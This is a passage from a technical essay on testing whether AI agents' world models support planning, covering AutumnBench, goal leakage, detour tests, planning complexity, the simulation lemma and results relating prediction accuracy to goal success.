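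Testers could measure how much learning during the test matters by having some runs skip exploration and go straight to the test phase. If an agent reaches a goal in 60% of runs with exploration and 55% without, exploration contributed little. In the 26 deterministic worlds, testers could also ask the agent for a complete plan before its first action, so that it can't learn from the results of its actions.

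### When the goal gives the answer away

A goal can also contain information about the rules. An agent that believes it can't reach the right half of the door world will learn from Goal B that there is probably a way in, and start looking for it. In a world where a click turns a cell blue, a target pattern of blue cells shows where to click.

The problem is worse when researchers measure what a model predicts instead of what an agent achieves. In *Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model*, Wang, Wei and Ling (2026) trained a model on scenes of four coloured shapes. The model received a scene, an action and an instruction, such as to move one shape to the left of another, and predicted where the shapes would be next. They then checked whether the predicted positions had the correct relation (left, right, above or below), which they did about 90% of the time.

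It was copying the instruction. When the researchers withheld the instruction, accuracy fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they gave a false instruction, the predicted positions matched it 94.5% of the time and the true scene only 2.3% of the time. They call this copying *instruction leakage*.

The same thing happened in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. A model that received the instruction scored 100%, but it also followed false instructions 100% of the time. The task didn't require this shortcut, since a model that saw only the grid scored 86%. In Language-Table, a block-pushing environment, the instructions name the blocks but not the direction to push. The researchers found no leakage there until they added the direction, and then the leak was weak.

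An agent plans poorly when its model copies the goal into its predictions. When the predictions depended on the instruction, the planner achieved the requested relation only 3% of the time, slightly less often than random actions did. With a model that had never received the instruction, it succeeded about 30% of the time. This makes sense because a model that predicts success for every action gives the planner no basis for choosing between them.

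The crudest form of leakage can't affect AutumnBench's planning score, because the testers check the real grid. But researchers who ask an agent to predict the result of its plan should do so before revealing the target. Wang and colleagues fixed their model by having it predict outcomes without the goal, then use the goal only to choose between them. Accuracy was then 88% with or without the instruction.

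Their control also suggests a better way to estimate how often an agent would reach the goal by chance. A tester could show the agent the wrong target, or none, and count how often the grid still matches the real target. This would measure how often the agent's own habits lead to the goal, which may differ a lot from how often random actions do.

### Good routes from a bad map

Luck and leaks can't explain how an agent reaches almost every new goal it receives. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, the study of Manhattan taxi routes, tested its models on start and destination pairs not in their training data. Between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid, and a model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Yet the street maps the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes made no sense.

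An agent can reach the goal without knowing the rules partly because legal moves are often easy to find. The study gives the example of a game in which players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, without any information about the board.

The researchers therefore forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

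| Routes the model was trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In the first row, a detour rate of 1% reduced the share of valid routes by 30 percentage points. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so only about a third of rides would include a detour at that rate. A single unexpected turn was apparently enough to make nearly any route invalid.

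The model trained on random walks performed much better, and later work suggests why. *World Modeling in Transformers* found that its internal activity identifies 99.6% of Manhattan's intersections with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 13% and 17% for the other two models. The random-walk model has a good map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position, especially on long rides unlike those in its training data. When the researchers strengthened its internal signal for that position, its success rate on a harsher detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

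So the original study was wrong to conclude that the random-walk model lacked a coherent map, but right about the other two. The detours revealed this difference, which ordinary routes could not have shown because all three models found valid ones at least 96% of the time.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up that studied planets instead of streets. The researchers trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions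 and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

### Is a partial model enough?

One could reply that these models learned what their tasks required. An agent can reach Goal A without knowing about the switch, just as a driver can get home without a map of the whole city. Researchers call a model *value equivalent* if it is accurate enough to judge the available choices correctly, even if it gets other things wrong.

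In the follow-up study, Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently had the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict moves, as they were originally trained to do.

This is a good defence of the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent knows the rules. A partial model is enough only while it covers the agent's goals and circumstances. The taxi model trained on shortest routes performed very well until someone forced it to take a wrong turn. In the Othello experiments, networks that relied less on the true board when learning something new also did worse on other questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces.

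### How to design a better test

Designers can start by choosing goals that random actions rarely reach. ARC Prize found that some of its preview games were too easy to solve by random search and said it would make later ones more resistant. On a 16×16 grid, AutumnBench's random agent has about a 48% chance of clicking a particular cell at least once in 1,000 steps. If a goal requires clicking three particular cells, the chance falls to about 11%, or lower if the order matters. Such goals can also be harder to plan for, which makes failures less informative, as the earlier odds calculation showed.

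A tight step limit makes an agent less likely to reach the goal by luck, without changing the goal. Karten's *Continual Harness* uses ARC-AGI-3's cutoff of five times the human number of actions. If a human takes 12 actions to reach Goal B, the limit would be 60. Only a third of random runs would click on the switch at least once within 60 actions, and the block would still have to get through the door and into the corner. The limit also leaves the agent less time to learn during the test, but an agent that knows the rules and plans badly can fail because of it.

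Setting several goals in each world makes an agent less likely to pass by luck or with partial knowledge of the rules. If a random agent has a 40% chance of reaching each of five goals, and the results are independent, it has about a 1% chance of reaching all five. The goals should depend on different rules, or an agent could reach them all with the same partial model. *AnyGoal* (2026) provides software for tests of this kind. It can evaluate a model trained on the Push-T task both on that task and on Avoid-T, which has a goal the model was not trained on.

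Finally, testers can change the starting layout. Suppose an agent has memorised a plan for Goal B that begins by clicking the switch. If the test starts with the door already open, that click will close it, and the block will get stuck at the wall. An agent that understands the switch will see that the doorway is black and leave the switch alone.

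## How can an agent know the rules and still miss the goal?

Warrier and colleagues tested a *simulator agent* that had the actual program behind each AutumnBench world and could run it to see what any action would do. It had nothing to learn about the rules, but it still scored well below people at planning.

The simulator agent sees the same grids as the language models and acts through the same interface. It searches for a sequence of actions that produces the target colours and returns the first one it finds. It looks at most ten actions ahead, and a second limit of ten restricts how widely it searches. Because some worlds involve chance, it repeats the procedure 10,000 times.

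### Searching for a plan

The agent uses *breadth-first search*, which checks every plan of one action, then every plan of two actions, and so on. In the door world, the search for Goal B starts with the block at (0,0) and the door closed. The program simulates all 30 actions from there. Right, down and a click on the switch each lead to a new state. The other 27 actions change nothing, so the program ignores them. It then simulates all 30 actions from each new state, keeps any states it hasn't seen before, and repeats the process.

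| Actions from the start | New states | What the search finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The starting position |
| 1 | 3 | The block at (1,0), the block at (0,1), or the door open |
| 2 to 4 | 12 | More positions in the left half, with the door open or closed |
| 5 | 4 | The block in the doorway, among others |
| 6 | 2 | The block past the wall at (3,2), among others |
| 7 to 8 | 11 | Most of the right half |
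| 9 | up to 6 | The block at (4,4), which satisfies Goal B |

The program finds a nine-action plan for Goal B after simulating at most 33 × 30 = 990 actions. It has already checked every plan with eight actions or fewer, so no shorter plan works. Ignoring repeated states makes the search much smaller, since there are about 20 trillion sequences of nine actions.

Most AutumnBench grids are much larger than this. On a 16×16 grid, an agent can click any of 256 cells, press one of four arrow keys or wait, which makes 261 possible actions. The table shows how long a computer would take to check every sequence of actions if it checked a billion per second.

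| Length of plan | Possible sequences | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 actions | 68,121 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 4 actions | 4.6 billion | 5 seconds |
| 6 actions | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 days |
| 8 actions | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 680 years |
| 10 actions | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 46 million years |

Ignoring repeated states helps a lot in worlds where most clicks do nothing. It helps less if every click colours a different cell, because ten clicks can then produce about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ different patterns.

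The simulator agent's limits keep the search short, but they also rule out many plans. Moving a block from one corner of a 16×16 grid to the opposite corner takes 30 moves, so an agent that looks ten actions ahead can't find the route. Waiting counts as an action, so the agent can't plan to wait 15 timesteps for a plant to grow. The random agent doesn't know the rules, but it gets 1,000 steps, so it could reach some of these goals by accident.

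Warrier and colleagues don't say whether the second limit applies to the actions tried from each state or to the states kept at each depth. If the agent tries only ten of the 261 actions from each state, it will usually leave out any particular click. If it keeps only ten states at each depth, it has to discard the rest without knowing which are closer to the goal.

So the simulator agent's low score is mostly evidence about its planner. Warrier and colleagues treat its results on the other two task types as an upper bound for prediction-based agents. They treat its planning result only as a reference point and say a learned policy could plausibly do better. People did better without seeing the programs, so a better planner must be able to reach many of the goals.

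Warrier and colleagues outline Monte Carlo tree search as one alternative. It simulates many possible futures, spending more time on actions that have led to good results, and can replan when something unexpected happens. But if the only reward is for reaching the goal, the search has no guidance until one of its simulations reaches it.

A person would probably work backward from the goal. The block has to reach the right half, which means passing through the door, so the door must be open. This splits Goal B into three shorter problems, which take one, four and four actions. Even if the agent doesn't skip repeated states, it has only 30 + 30⁴ + 30⁴ ≈ 1.6 million sequences to check, instead of 20 trillion. But to split the goal this way, the agent has to know that it should open the door first. It could simulate the result of any action and still not know this.

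### Is planning always this hard?

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that planning from a compact description of the rules is PSPACE-complete in general. STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, 1971) describes a state as a list of facts, each true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which are the facts it changes. For example, clicking the switch to open the door would require the door to be closed, and would change that fact.

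Planning is difficult because a short description can cover a huge number of states. With 100 facts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) notes that planning belongs to this class because a program can divide and conquer. To find out whether the goal is reachable, the program guesses a state halfway along the plan, then checks whether it can get from the start to that state and from there to the goal by splitting each half in the same way. With 100 facts, it needs about 100 rounds of splitting and stores only one halfway state per round, which takes roughly a kilobyte of memory.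 But trying all the possible halfway states would take far too long to be practical.

"Complete" means that every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into a planning problem without becoming much larger. A program that solved every planning problem quickly could therefore solve all of those problems quickly, and computer scientists generally believe that no such program exists.

Planning can be hard even when the rules are simple. *Intermediate Results* shows that planning is still PSPACE-complete when each action changes a single fact and has at most two preconditions, which disproves a conjecture of Bylander's.

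The same is true of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares on a grid. Culberson's *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997) showed how to build a computer with a fixed amount of memory out of walls and boxes. The resulting puzzle can be solved only if the computer's program accepts its input. Deciding whether a Sokoban level is solvable can therefore be as hard as working out what such a program will do.

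These results describe the worst case as problems grow, so they don't imply that any particular small puzzle is hard. The door world has 41 states, and a computer can check all of them almost instantly. Many large problems are manageable too. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that planning programs work well in a wide range of settings. It cites Bylander's explanation that successful programs use the structure of the particular problem, as the person working backward from Goal B does.

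### When a good plan goes wrong

A plan can be right when the agent makes it and still fail by chance. Suppose the switch in the door world is worn and works only half the time. An agent that clicks once and then makes its eight moves without looking will reach Goal B half the time. Clicking twice before moving doesn't help, because if both clicks work, the second one closes the door again. Any fixed number of clicks at the start leaves the door open half the time.

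An agent that watches the grid can keep clicking until (2,2) turns black, which takes two clicks on average. An agent that doesn't look could still do better by moving the block next to the door, then repeatedly clicking once and pressing the right arrow three times. Each round gives the block another 50% chance of getting through, and later clicks do no harm once it is through. But the agent would have to plan for the possibility that the switch fails.

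People face an extra difficulty because the browser version keeps running while they think. It updates eight times per second, so a typical human reaction takes about two timesteps. Someone who knows exactly when to fire a bullet in the Mario world may still fire it too late.

Other plans fail because the agent knows the rules but not the current state. In the toy grid with the falling drops, an agent that clicks the first column before testing the hidden colour elsewhere may put a blue cell in the corner where the goal needs a red one. The goal is then impossible to reach, because drops never move after they land.

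Sokoban is full of mistakes like this. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, as Wikipedia's *Sokoban* article explains. Trying something just to see what happens is a good way to explore in AutumnBench's interaction phase, when the agent can reset without penalty, but doing the same in the test phase can ruin the attempt.

Small errors in an agent's model matter more when its actions can't be undone. If the agent misjudges how far a box will slide, it wastes a few actions if it can undo the push, but it may no longer be able to reach the goal if it can't.

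### Misreading the goal or giving up

A language model may also know what to do but aim at the wrong cell. In AutumnBench, the click command gives the column first and then the row, while the grid is a list of rows. The switch at (0,4) is therefore the first entry in the fifth row. If a model swaps the numbers, it clicks (4,0), in the top right corner, where nothing happens.

Claude 4 Sonnet mixed up its coordinates in the published notes from a prediction task. While exploring, it described a blue cell's move from (7,7) to (6,7) as a move left. During the test, it described the same change as a move up. It had also just described a move from (7,7) to (7,8) as a move down, so it was treating both numbers as the row. In a planning task, this kind of confusion could lead a model that knows the rules perfectly to click the wrong cells.

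Misreading the mask can be just as damaging. A model that overlooks it may try to match the entire target grid instead of only the marked subgrid. In the door world, this might only require one extra click to close the door, but in a world where other objects move at random, matching every cell could be practically impossible.

The model might then decide it is stuck and quit, which the rules allow. Quitting guarantees a score of 0, while acting at random for 1,000 steps reaches the average AutumnBench goal about 40% of the time. An agent trying to maximize its score should therefore keep acting, even if it has run out of ideas. Quitting and failing both score 0, so testers would need to report separately how often each model quits.

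### Can language models plan when they know the rules?

To test whether knowing the rules is enough to reach the goal, researchers can give an agent a puzzle whose rules they state in full. A common choice is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

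*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses nine puzzles that can be made harder without changing their rules. If a model solves a puzzle with five disks but fails with ten, it is unlikely to have misunderstood the rules.

But the failure may not show that the model is bad at planning either. Suppose a model knows the correct method for any number of disks but makes a mistake on one move in a thousand, without noticing. It will solve the seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves, about 88% of the time. With ten disks and 1,023 moves, its success rate falls to 36%, and with 15 disks and 32,767 moves, it will almost never succeed.

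The results also depend on which model researchers test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) disputes earlier reports that language models can't solve the Tower of Hanoi with more than six disks, noting that one influential paper reported results only for Claude models. In its own test, GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, solved 73% of the problems without help. A method built around PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, raised the success rate to 91%.

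The instructions in that test also required the shortest solution, whereas AutumnBench accepts any route to the goal. The Sokoban puzzles were limited to corridors 90 to 100 cells long because earlier results had shown that language models already did very well on shorter ones.

Models trained specifically to plan can do well on long problems. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) reports average success rates above 99% on two puzzles, stacking blocks and sorting pancakes by flipping part of the stack. On the Tower of Hanoi with 1 to 15 disks, the average was 92%. The failures came mainly from arithmetic with numbers the model hadn't seen in training, and they disappeared when the researchers handled the arithmetic separately.

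These models receive only the information that matters for the next step. *Planning with Transformers* argues that irrelevant information would otherwise build up and make mistakes more likely as the plan goes on. AutumnBench instead gives language models their full history at every step, though longer histories didn't seem to lower the scores of o3 or Qwen3-235B.

The Tower of Hanoi is also an unusually easy puzzle to plan for, despite its long solutions. To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the nine back on top of it. The same method works for the nine, and so on down to one. The method is a standard textbook example, so a language model can succeed by remembering it. Sokoban is closer to AutumnBench because each new layout needs its own plan.

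None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to discover the rules as well as plan, which suggests that it would do well at small puzzles with stated rules. Poor planning is a more likely explanation for the failures of the older models that Warrier and colleagues tested, though their scores alone can't confirm it.

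## Do better predictions lead to more goals reached?

The simulator agent had perfect predictions and a weak planner. If an agent instead has a perfect planner and slightly wrong predictions, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how much the errors can reduce its success at reaching goals.

### How small errors add up

If a switch opens a door 50% of the time and an agent's model predicts 51%, the *total variation distance* between the model's prediction and the real probabilities is 0.01. This distance is the largest difference between the predicted and real probabilities of any outcome of an action. We assume it is at most ε for every action in every state.

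Now imagine carrying out the same plan twice, once in the real world and once in the model. While the two runs are in the same state, we can pair up their chance events so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, and runs that stay together succeed or fail together. If p is the plan's true chance of success and p̂ is the chance the model predicts, then

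|p − p̂| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

With ε = 0.01 and H = 20, the prediction can be wrong by at most 20 percentage points, or 18.2 using the more exact middle expression.

Choosing between plans can double the effect of prediction errors, because the model may underestimate the best plan and overestimate a worse one. Suppose the best plan works 90% of the time and another works 54% of the time. The model's estimates for both could be about 72%, with the worse plan slightly ahead, and a perfect planner would then choose the worse plan. In general, the chosen plan's success rate can be at most 2Hε below the best plan's, which is 40 percentage points here. If the planner also chooses a plan whose estimated success rate is η below the model's highest estimate, the limit becomes 2Hε + η.

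This bound comes from the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to work out how much exploration an agent needs. The lemma is usually applied to the sum of rewards over time. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the error then grows with the square of the horizon, because one wrong step can make the agent miss every later reward. When a goal counts only once, the bound is Hε, which grows only linearly with the horizon.

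Lobel and Parr (2024) tightened the lemma in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Suppose each step gives a known reward between 0 and 1, each later reward counts for 1% less than the one before, and ε = 0.01. The total reward is then at most 100. The original lemma allows the model's estimate to be off by 99, almost the entire possible range, while the new bound allows about 50. They also proved that no tighter bound is possible from the same assumptions. The goal version has a similar worst case. If a plan always works, but the model predicts a 1% chance of a fatal accident at each of 20 steps, the model's estimate of the plan's chance of success is 81.8%, which is off by the full 18.2 points.

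### Looking after each action

Many errors do less damage than this because the agent can look and plan again, as it could with the worn switch. Suppose a block has to move 20 cells, and each key press has a 1% chance of doing nothing, which the model doesn't predict. An agent that presses 20 times without looking fails 18.2% of the time. An agent that looks after each press fails 1.9% of the time if it has one spare action, and about 0.1% of the time if it has two.

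Replanning helps less when the model's predictions are wrong in the same way each time. For example, an agent whose model of the door world omits the switch can replan a hundred times without finding a route to Goal B.

### Which predictions are wrong?

The bound above depends on the model's worst error anywhere in the world. In a deterministic world, a model that predicts a single next state is either completely right or completely wrong about each action, so one mistake, even in a distant corner, makes ε = 1 and the bound useless.

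*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the model. Errors elsewhere don't count, so a model's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether an agent will reach a goal.

The door world has 1,230 combinations of state and action. The table compares four faulty models, each paired with a planner that finds the shortest route to Goal B.

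| What the model gets wrong | Wrong predictions | Accuracy | Result for Goal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts that nothing ever changes | 148 | 88.0% | Finds no plan |
| Predicts that left, up and a second click on the switch do nothing | 74 | 94.0% | Reaches the goal in nine actions |
| Predicts that clicking the switch does nothing | 40 | 96.7% | Finds no plan |
| Predicts that pressing right at (1,0) moves the block through the wall to (3,0) | 2 | 99.8% | Chooses a plan that fails |

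The second model makes the most mistakes of the last three, but it is the only one that leads to the goal. Its errors concern actions that the agent doesn't need.

The last model is almost perfect, but its one error creates a false shortcut. The planner finds a seven-action route through the wall and chooses it over the real nine-action route through the door. The block gets stuck at (1,0). If the agent replans from there without correcting its model, the shortest route in the model still goes through the wall, so the agent will keep pressing right forever.

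A planner searches for whatever the model rates most highly, so it can run into the model's errors more often than it would by chance. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) write in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one.

The same thing happens when errors are random. Suppose 100 plans each have a 50% chance of success, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to have about a 75% chance of success, on average. If we add a plan that has a 70% chance of success, and the model estimates it correctly, the planner will still choose one of the worse plans about 90% of the time. This problem grows as the planner compares more plans, so a better search can raise the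 success rate that a poor model predicts without making the agent more successful.

### Training for accuracy, testing for success

Researchers usually train a model to predict the next state, then use it to pursue a goal. Lambert, Amos and colleagues call the difference between these two aims *objective mismatch* (*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

The researchers studied 1,000 models of cartpole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. They measured the probability each model assigned to what happened next, and then the reward an agent got by planning with that model. On recordings of expert runs, models that predicted better tended to lead to higher reward. On data covering the full range of states, the researchers found no clear trend. We would expect this if only errors near a successful route matter.

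The researchers then looked for a model that predicted well but controlled the cart badly. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only the last layer of its network, which had about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the model's predictions on the validation data became slightly more accurate. The planned actions were similar except at one point. This shows that a model can predict better and still control the cart much worse, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers searched for this one deliberately.

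One remedy is to focus training on the predictions that matter for reaching the goal. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near the best route, which helped when data was scarce. But models trained only on points very close to that route did worse, because the agent sometimes strayed from it and then needed predictions the model couldn't provide. The method also requires knowing the best route in advance.

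An agent exploring an AutumnBench world doesn't know the goal, so it can't tell which errors will matter. This gives it more reason to learn the whole world than an agent with a single task has. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly argues that a model that fits only the situations its agent usually meets is often acceptable for one task, but not when the environment changes.

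### How wrong can a useful model be?

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) give a precise answer in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Let v be a function that gives each state a number, such as how promising it is for reaching a goal. To evaluate a policy π, a planner repeatedly calculates

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ·v(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount on future rewards, and E is the average over what might happen. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result with either model, for every policy and function in those sets. They don't have to predict the same next states.

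For example, suppose a model of the door world confuses right and down at the start, so it predicts the wrong cell for both keys. Both cells are eight actions from Goal B, so if v depends only on the distance to that goal, the error doesn't change the calculation. An agent that checks the grid after its first move is no worse off. If the block's target were (1,0) instead, the same error could send the agent the wrong way.

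Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, until only the true one remains. In the door world, a general model gives each state and action a probability for each of 41 possible next states. The probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves 40 free numbers. Requiring the model to get the average of one function v right puts one condition on those 40 numbers. Even if the requirement covers every action, it would take 40 independent functions to leave only the true model.

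A model can therefore have many errors and still work for planning to a single goal, but it can have far fewer if it must work for a varied set of goals. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of programs such as MuZero, which learns to play games by planning with a model that doesn't have to reproduce the screen.

### What happens in practice

Recent studies of language agents have measured both prediction and success. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent predictions of what its next action would do. The agent did household tasks in ALFWorld and simple science experiments in ScienceWorld, both of which are text environments. It had five attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

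The table shows results for one agent based on Gemma-4-26B, a Google language model. "Accuracy" is how often the predicted text exactly matched the real text on a separate set of recordings. ITP-I and RAWM-φ are earlier methods, and WorldEvolver is the researchers' own.

| Source of predictions | ALFWorld accuracy | ALFWorld tasks solved (of 134) | ScienceWorld accuracy | ScienceWorld tasks solved (of 90) |
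|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32 | – | 40 |
| ITP-I | 1.5% | 34 | 0.4% | 31 |
| RAWM-φ | 20.1% | 30 | 14.9% | 39 |
| WorldEvolver | 52.9% | 33 | 51.6% | 42 |
| WorldEvolver, showing only confident predictions | 52.9% | 35 | 51.6% | 47 |

In ScienceWorld, agents solved more tasks when their predictions were more accurate. In ALFWorld, accuracy rose from 1.5% to 52.9% with almost no effect on success. The number of solved tasks there differed by at most five out of 134, which could easily be chance. Withholding uncertain predictions helped in both environments, which suggests that knowing when to ignore a model's predictions can be as useful as improving the model.

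Predictions can also make an agent solve fewer tasks. An agent based on the stronger GPT-5.4-mini solved 66 ALFWorld tasks without a separate world model, but only 52 with ITP-I's predictions.

Zhang and colleagues also cleared WorldEvolver's memory between episodes. Its prediction accuracy in ScienceWorld fell from 51.6% to 20.7%, but the agent's success rate fell by only about one percentage point. They explain that a wrong forecast matters only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct after seeing the result. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two drops, because the agent kept its memory across all five attempts at a task, while the prediction test cleared the memory before every recording.

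Results are similarly mixed for models written as computer code. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that imitate four Atari games. They compared these programs with two other sources of predictions, using the same five language models as planners. They measured accuracy by how often the predicted position of the player's character a few frames later was exactly right.

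In 44 of the 56 pairs of sources that differed in accuracy, the more accurate source did at least as well in the game. The researchers conclude that accuracy is a useful proxy for success. But 28 of the 44 were ties, many of them in games where neither source scored anything. Among the other 28 pairs, the more accurate source did better in 16 and worse in 12. Coin tosses would give a result at least that favourable about 29% of the time.

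Even perfect short-term predictions didn't guarantee a high score. In the shooting game Assault, one planner scored 21 when it could preview each action in the real game, and 84 when it used Mind-Studio's program, which predicted correctly for 95% of the actions the planner chose. Each score comes from one run, so luck may explain much of the difference. The previews covered only eight frames and held one action for all of them, so the planner had to work out any longer strategy itself. The accuracy measure also excluded the enemies, whose movements can determine whether a shot hits.

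Learning to predict can also affect how an agent acts even when it doesn't use a separate model. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model first to predict what would happen in ALFWorld and then to complete tasks there. One version learned to reproduce the exact text of the next observation, while another received a reward when its prediction was close enough in meaning.

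| Prediction training | Success on unfamiliar tasks before training to act | Success after training to act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 71.9% |
| Reproduce the exact text | 2.1% | 55.2% |
| Match the meaning | 31.8% | 81.8% |

Prediction training therefore helped or hurt depending on what counted as a good prediction. Xu and colleagues suggest that the first version may have learned surface patterns in the text instead of how the environment works, but they leave a systematic test to future work.

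### Prediction and planning on AutumnBench

AutumnBench also measures both abilities. Random guessing on its six-option masked-frame task averages 16.7%, so the third column corrects for chance.

| Model | Masked-frame score | Corrected for chance | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 33% | 55.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 16% | 34.9% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 13% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11% | 20.9% |
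| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 11% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 3% | 20.9% |

Models that predicted better generally planned better. The correlation is 0.91, but it falls to 0.63 without Claude Opus 4.6. With only five points, a correlation that size could easily arise by chance.

The lower prediction scores are also hard to tell apart from guessing. Guessing on all 43 problems would produce a score of 25.6% or more about 9% of the time, and Qwen3-235B's score is well within the normal range for guessing. The planning scores also include some luck, but no single correction for it works for every goal.

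Even a strong correlation across models wouldn't show that better predictions caused better planning. A more capable model may read grids more accurately, remember more and make fewer careless mistakes, all of which help with both tasks. Warrier and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.99 between masked-frame prediction and SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, which is higher than the 0.87 between masked-frame prediction and planning. Predicting coloured cells is unlikely to be what makes a model good at fixing software, so prediction can correlate strongly with another skill without causing it.

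Comparing the two tasks within each model would be more informative, because it holds the model's general ability fixed. If Claude Opus 4.6's successes on the two tasks were unrelated, it should succeed at both in about 11 of the 43 worlds. Succeeding at both in many more would suggest that what it learned about a particular world helped with both tasks, although some worlds may just be easier. The two tasks can also depend on different rules, so a model might correctly predict how a plant grows and still fail to reach a goal that requires opening a door.

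## How can planning skill and model accuracy be measured separately?

When an agent misses its goal, the score alone doesn't show whether the model or the planner was at fault. *Dual Exam* (2026) paired GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose actions, with Seedance 2.5, a video model that generated what happened next. The pair completed none of the paper's 150 tasks, and the outcomes didn't show which of the two had caused each failure. *Dual Exam* then tested agents with fixed environment responses and world models with fixed actions, but the two tests used different tasks and metrics, so their scores can't be compared.

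Replacing one part of the agent at a time while keeping the same goals is more informative. *Agentic World Modeling* points out that either the model or the planner can be changed while the other stays the same.

### Four versions of one agent

Suppose testers give an agent 100 goals under four conditions. The agent uses either its own model or the true rules, and either its own planner or a strong search program. This table shows invented numbers of goals reached.

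| | Agent's own planner | Strong search |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own model | 35 | 45 |
| True rules | 50 | 90 |

Replacing the agent's model with the true rules lets the agent's own planner reach 15 more goals and a strong search reach 45 more. The 45 better measures how much the model's errors matter, because poor planning doesn't mask them. Similarly, replacing the agent's planner with a strong search adds only 10 goals with the agent's model but 40 with the true rules. The 40 better measures the agent's planning, because both planners are using the correct rules.

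A developer can still use the smaller numbers to see how much the agent would gain from improving only its model or only its planner.

Replacing the model alone gains 15 goals and replacing the planner alone gains 10, but replacing both gains 55, which is 30 more than the separate gains combined. Those 30 goals need both changes. Goal B in the door world would be one of them if the agent didn't know about the switch and couldn't plan nine actions ahead. Knowing about the switch wouldn't be enough because the agent still couldn't plan that far, and a better planner couldn't find a route through a door that the model represents as a wall.

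There is therefore no single correct way to divide the 55 goals between the model and the planner. Replacing the model first credits it with 15 goals and the planner with 40. Replacing the planner first credits it with 10 and the model with 45. Averaging the two orders gives 30 for the model and 25 for the planner, but the average doesn't show that more than half the gain depends on changing both.

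The effects can also overlap. Suppose an agent could reach a goal by a short route that uses a rule it doesn't know, or by a long route that it could work out with a better planner. Either learning the rule or improving the planner would be enough, so the separate gains would add up to more than the joint gain. A stronger planner can even make the agent perform worse if it finds a false shortcut in the model that a weaker one would have missed.

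Testers need many goals to measure this. With AutumnBench's 43 goals and the same percentages, the 30-point extra gain from changing both parts would have a standard error of about 14 points if the four scores were independent. Using the same goals in all four conditions and comparing the results goal by goal would reduce the standard error to about 7 points in this example.

### What does it mean to give an agent the rules?

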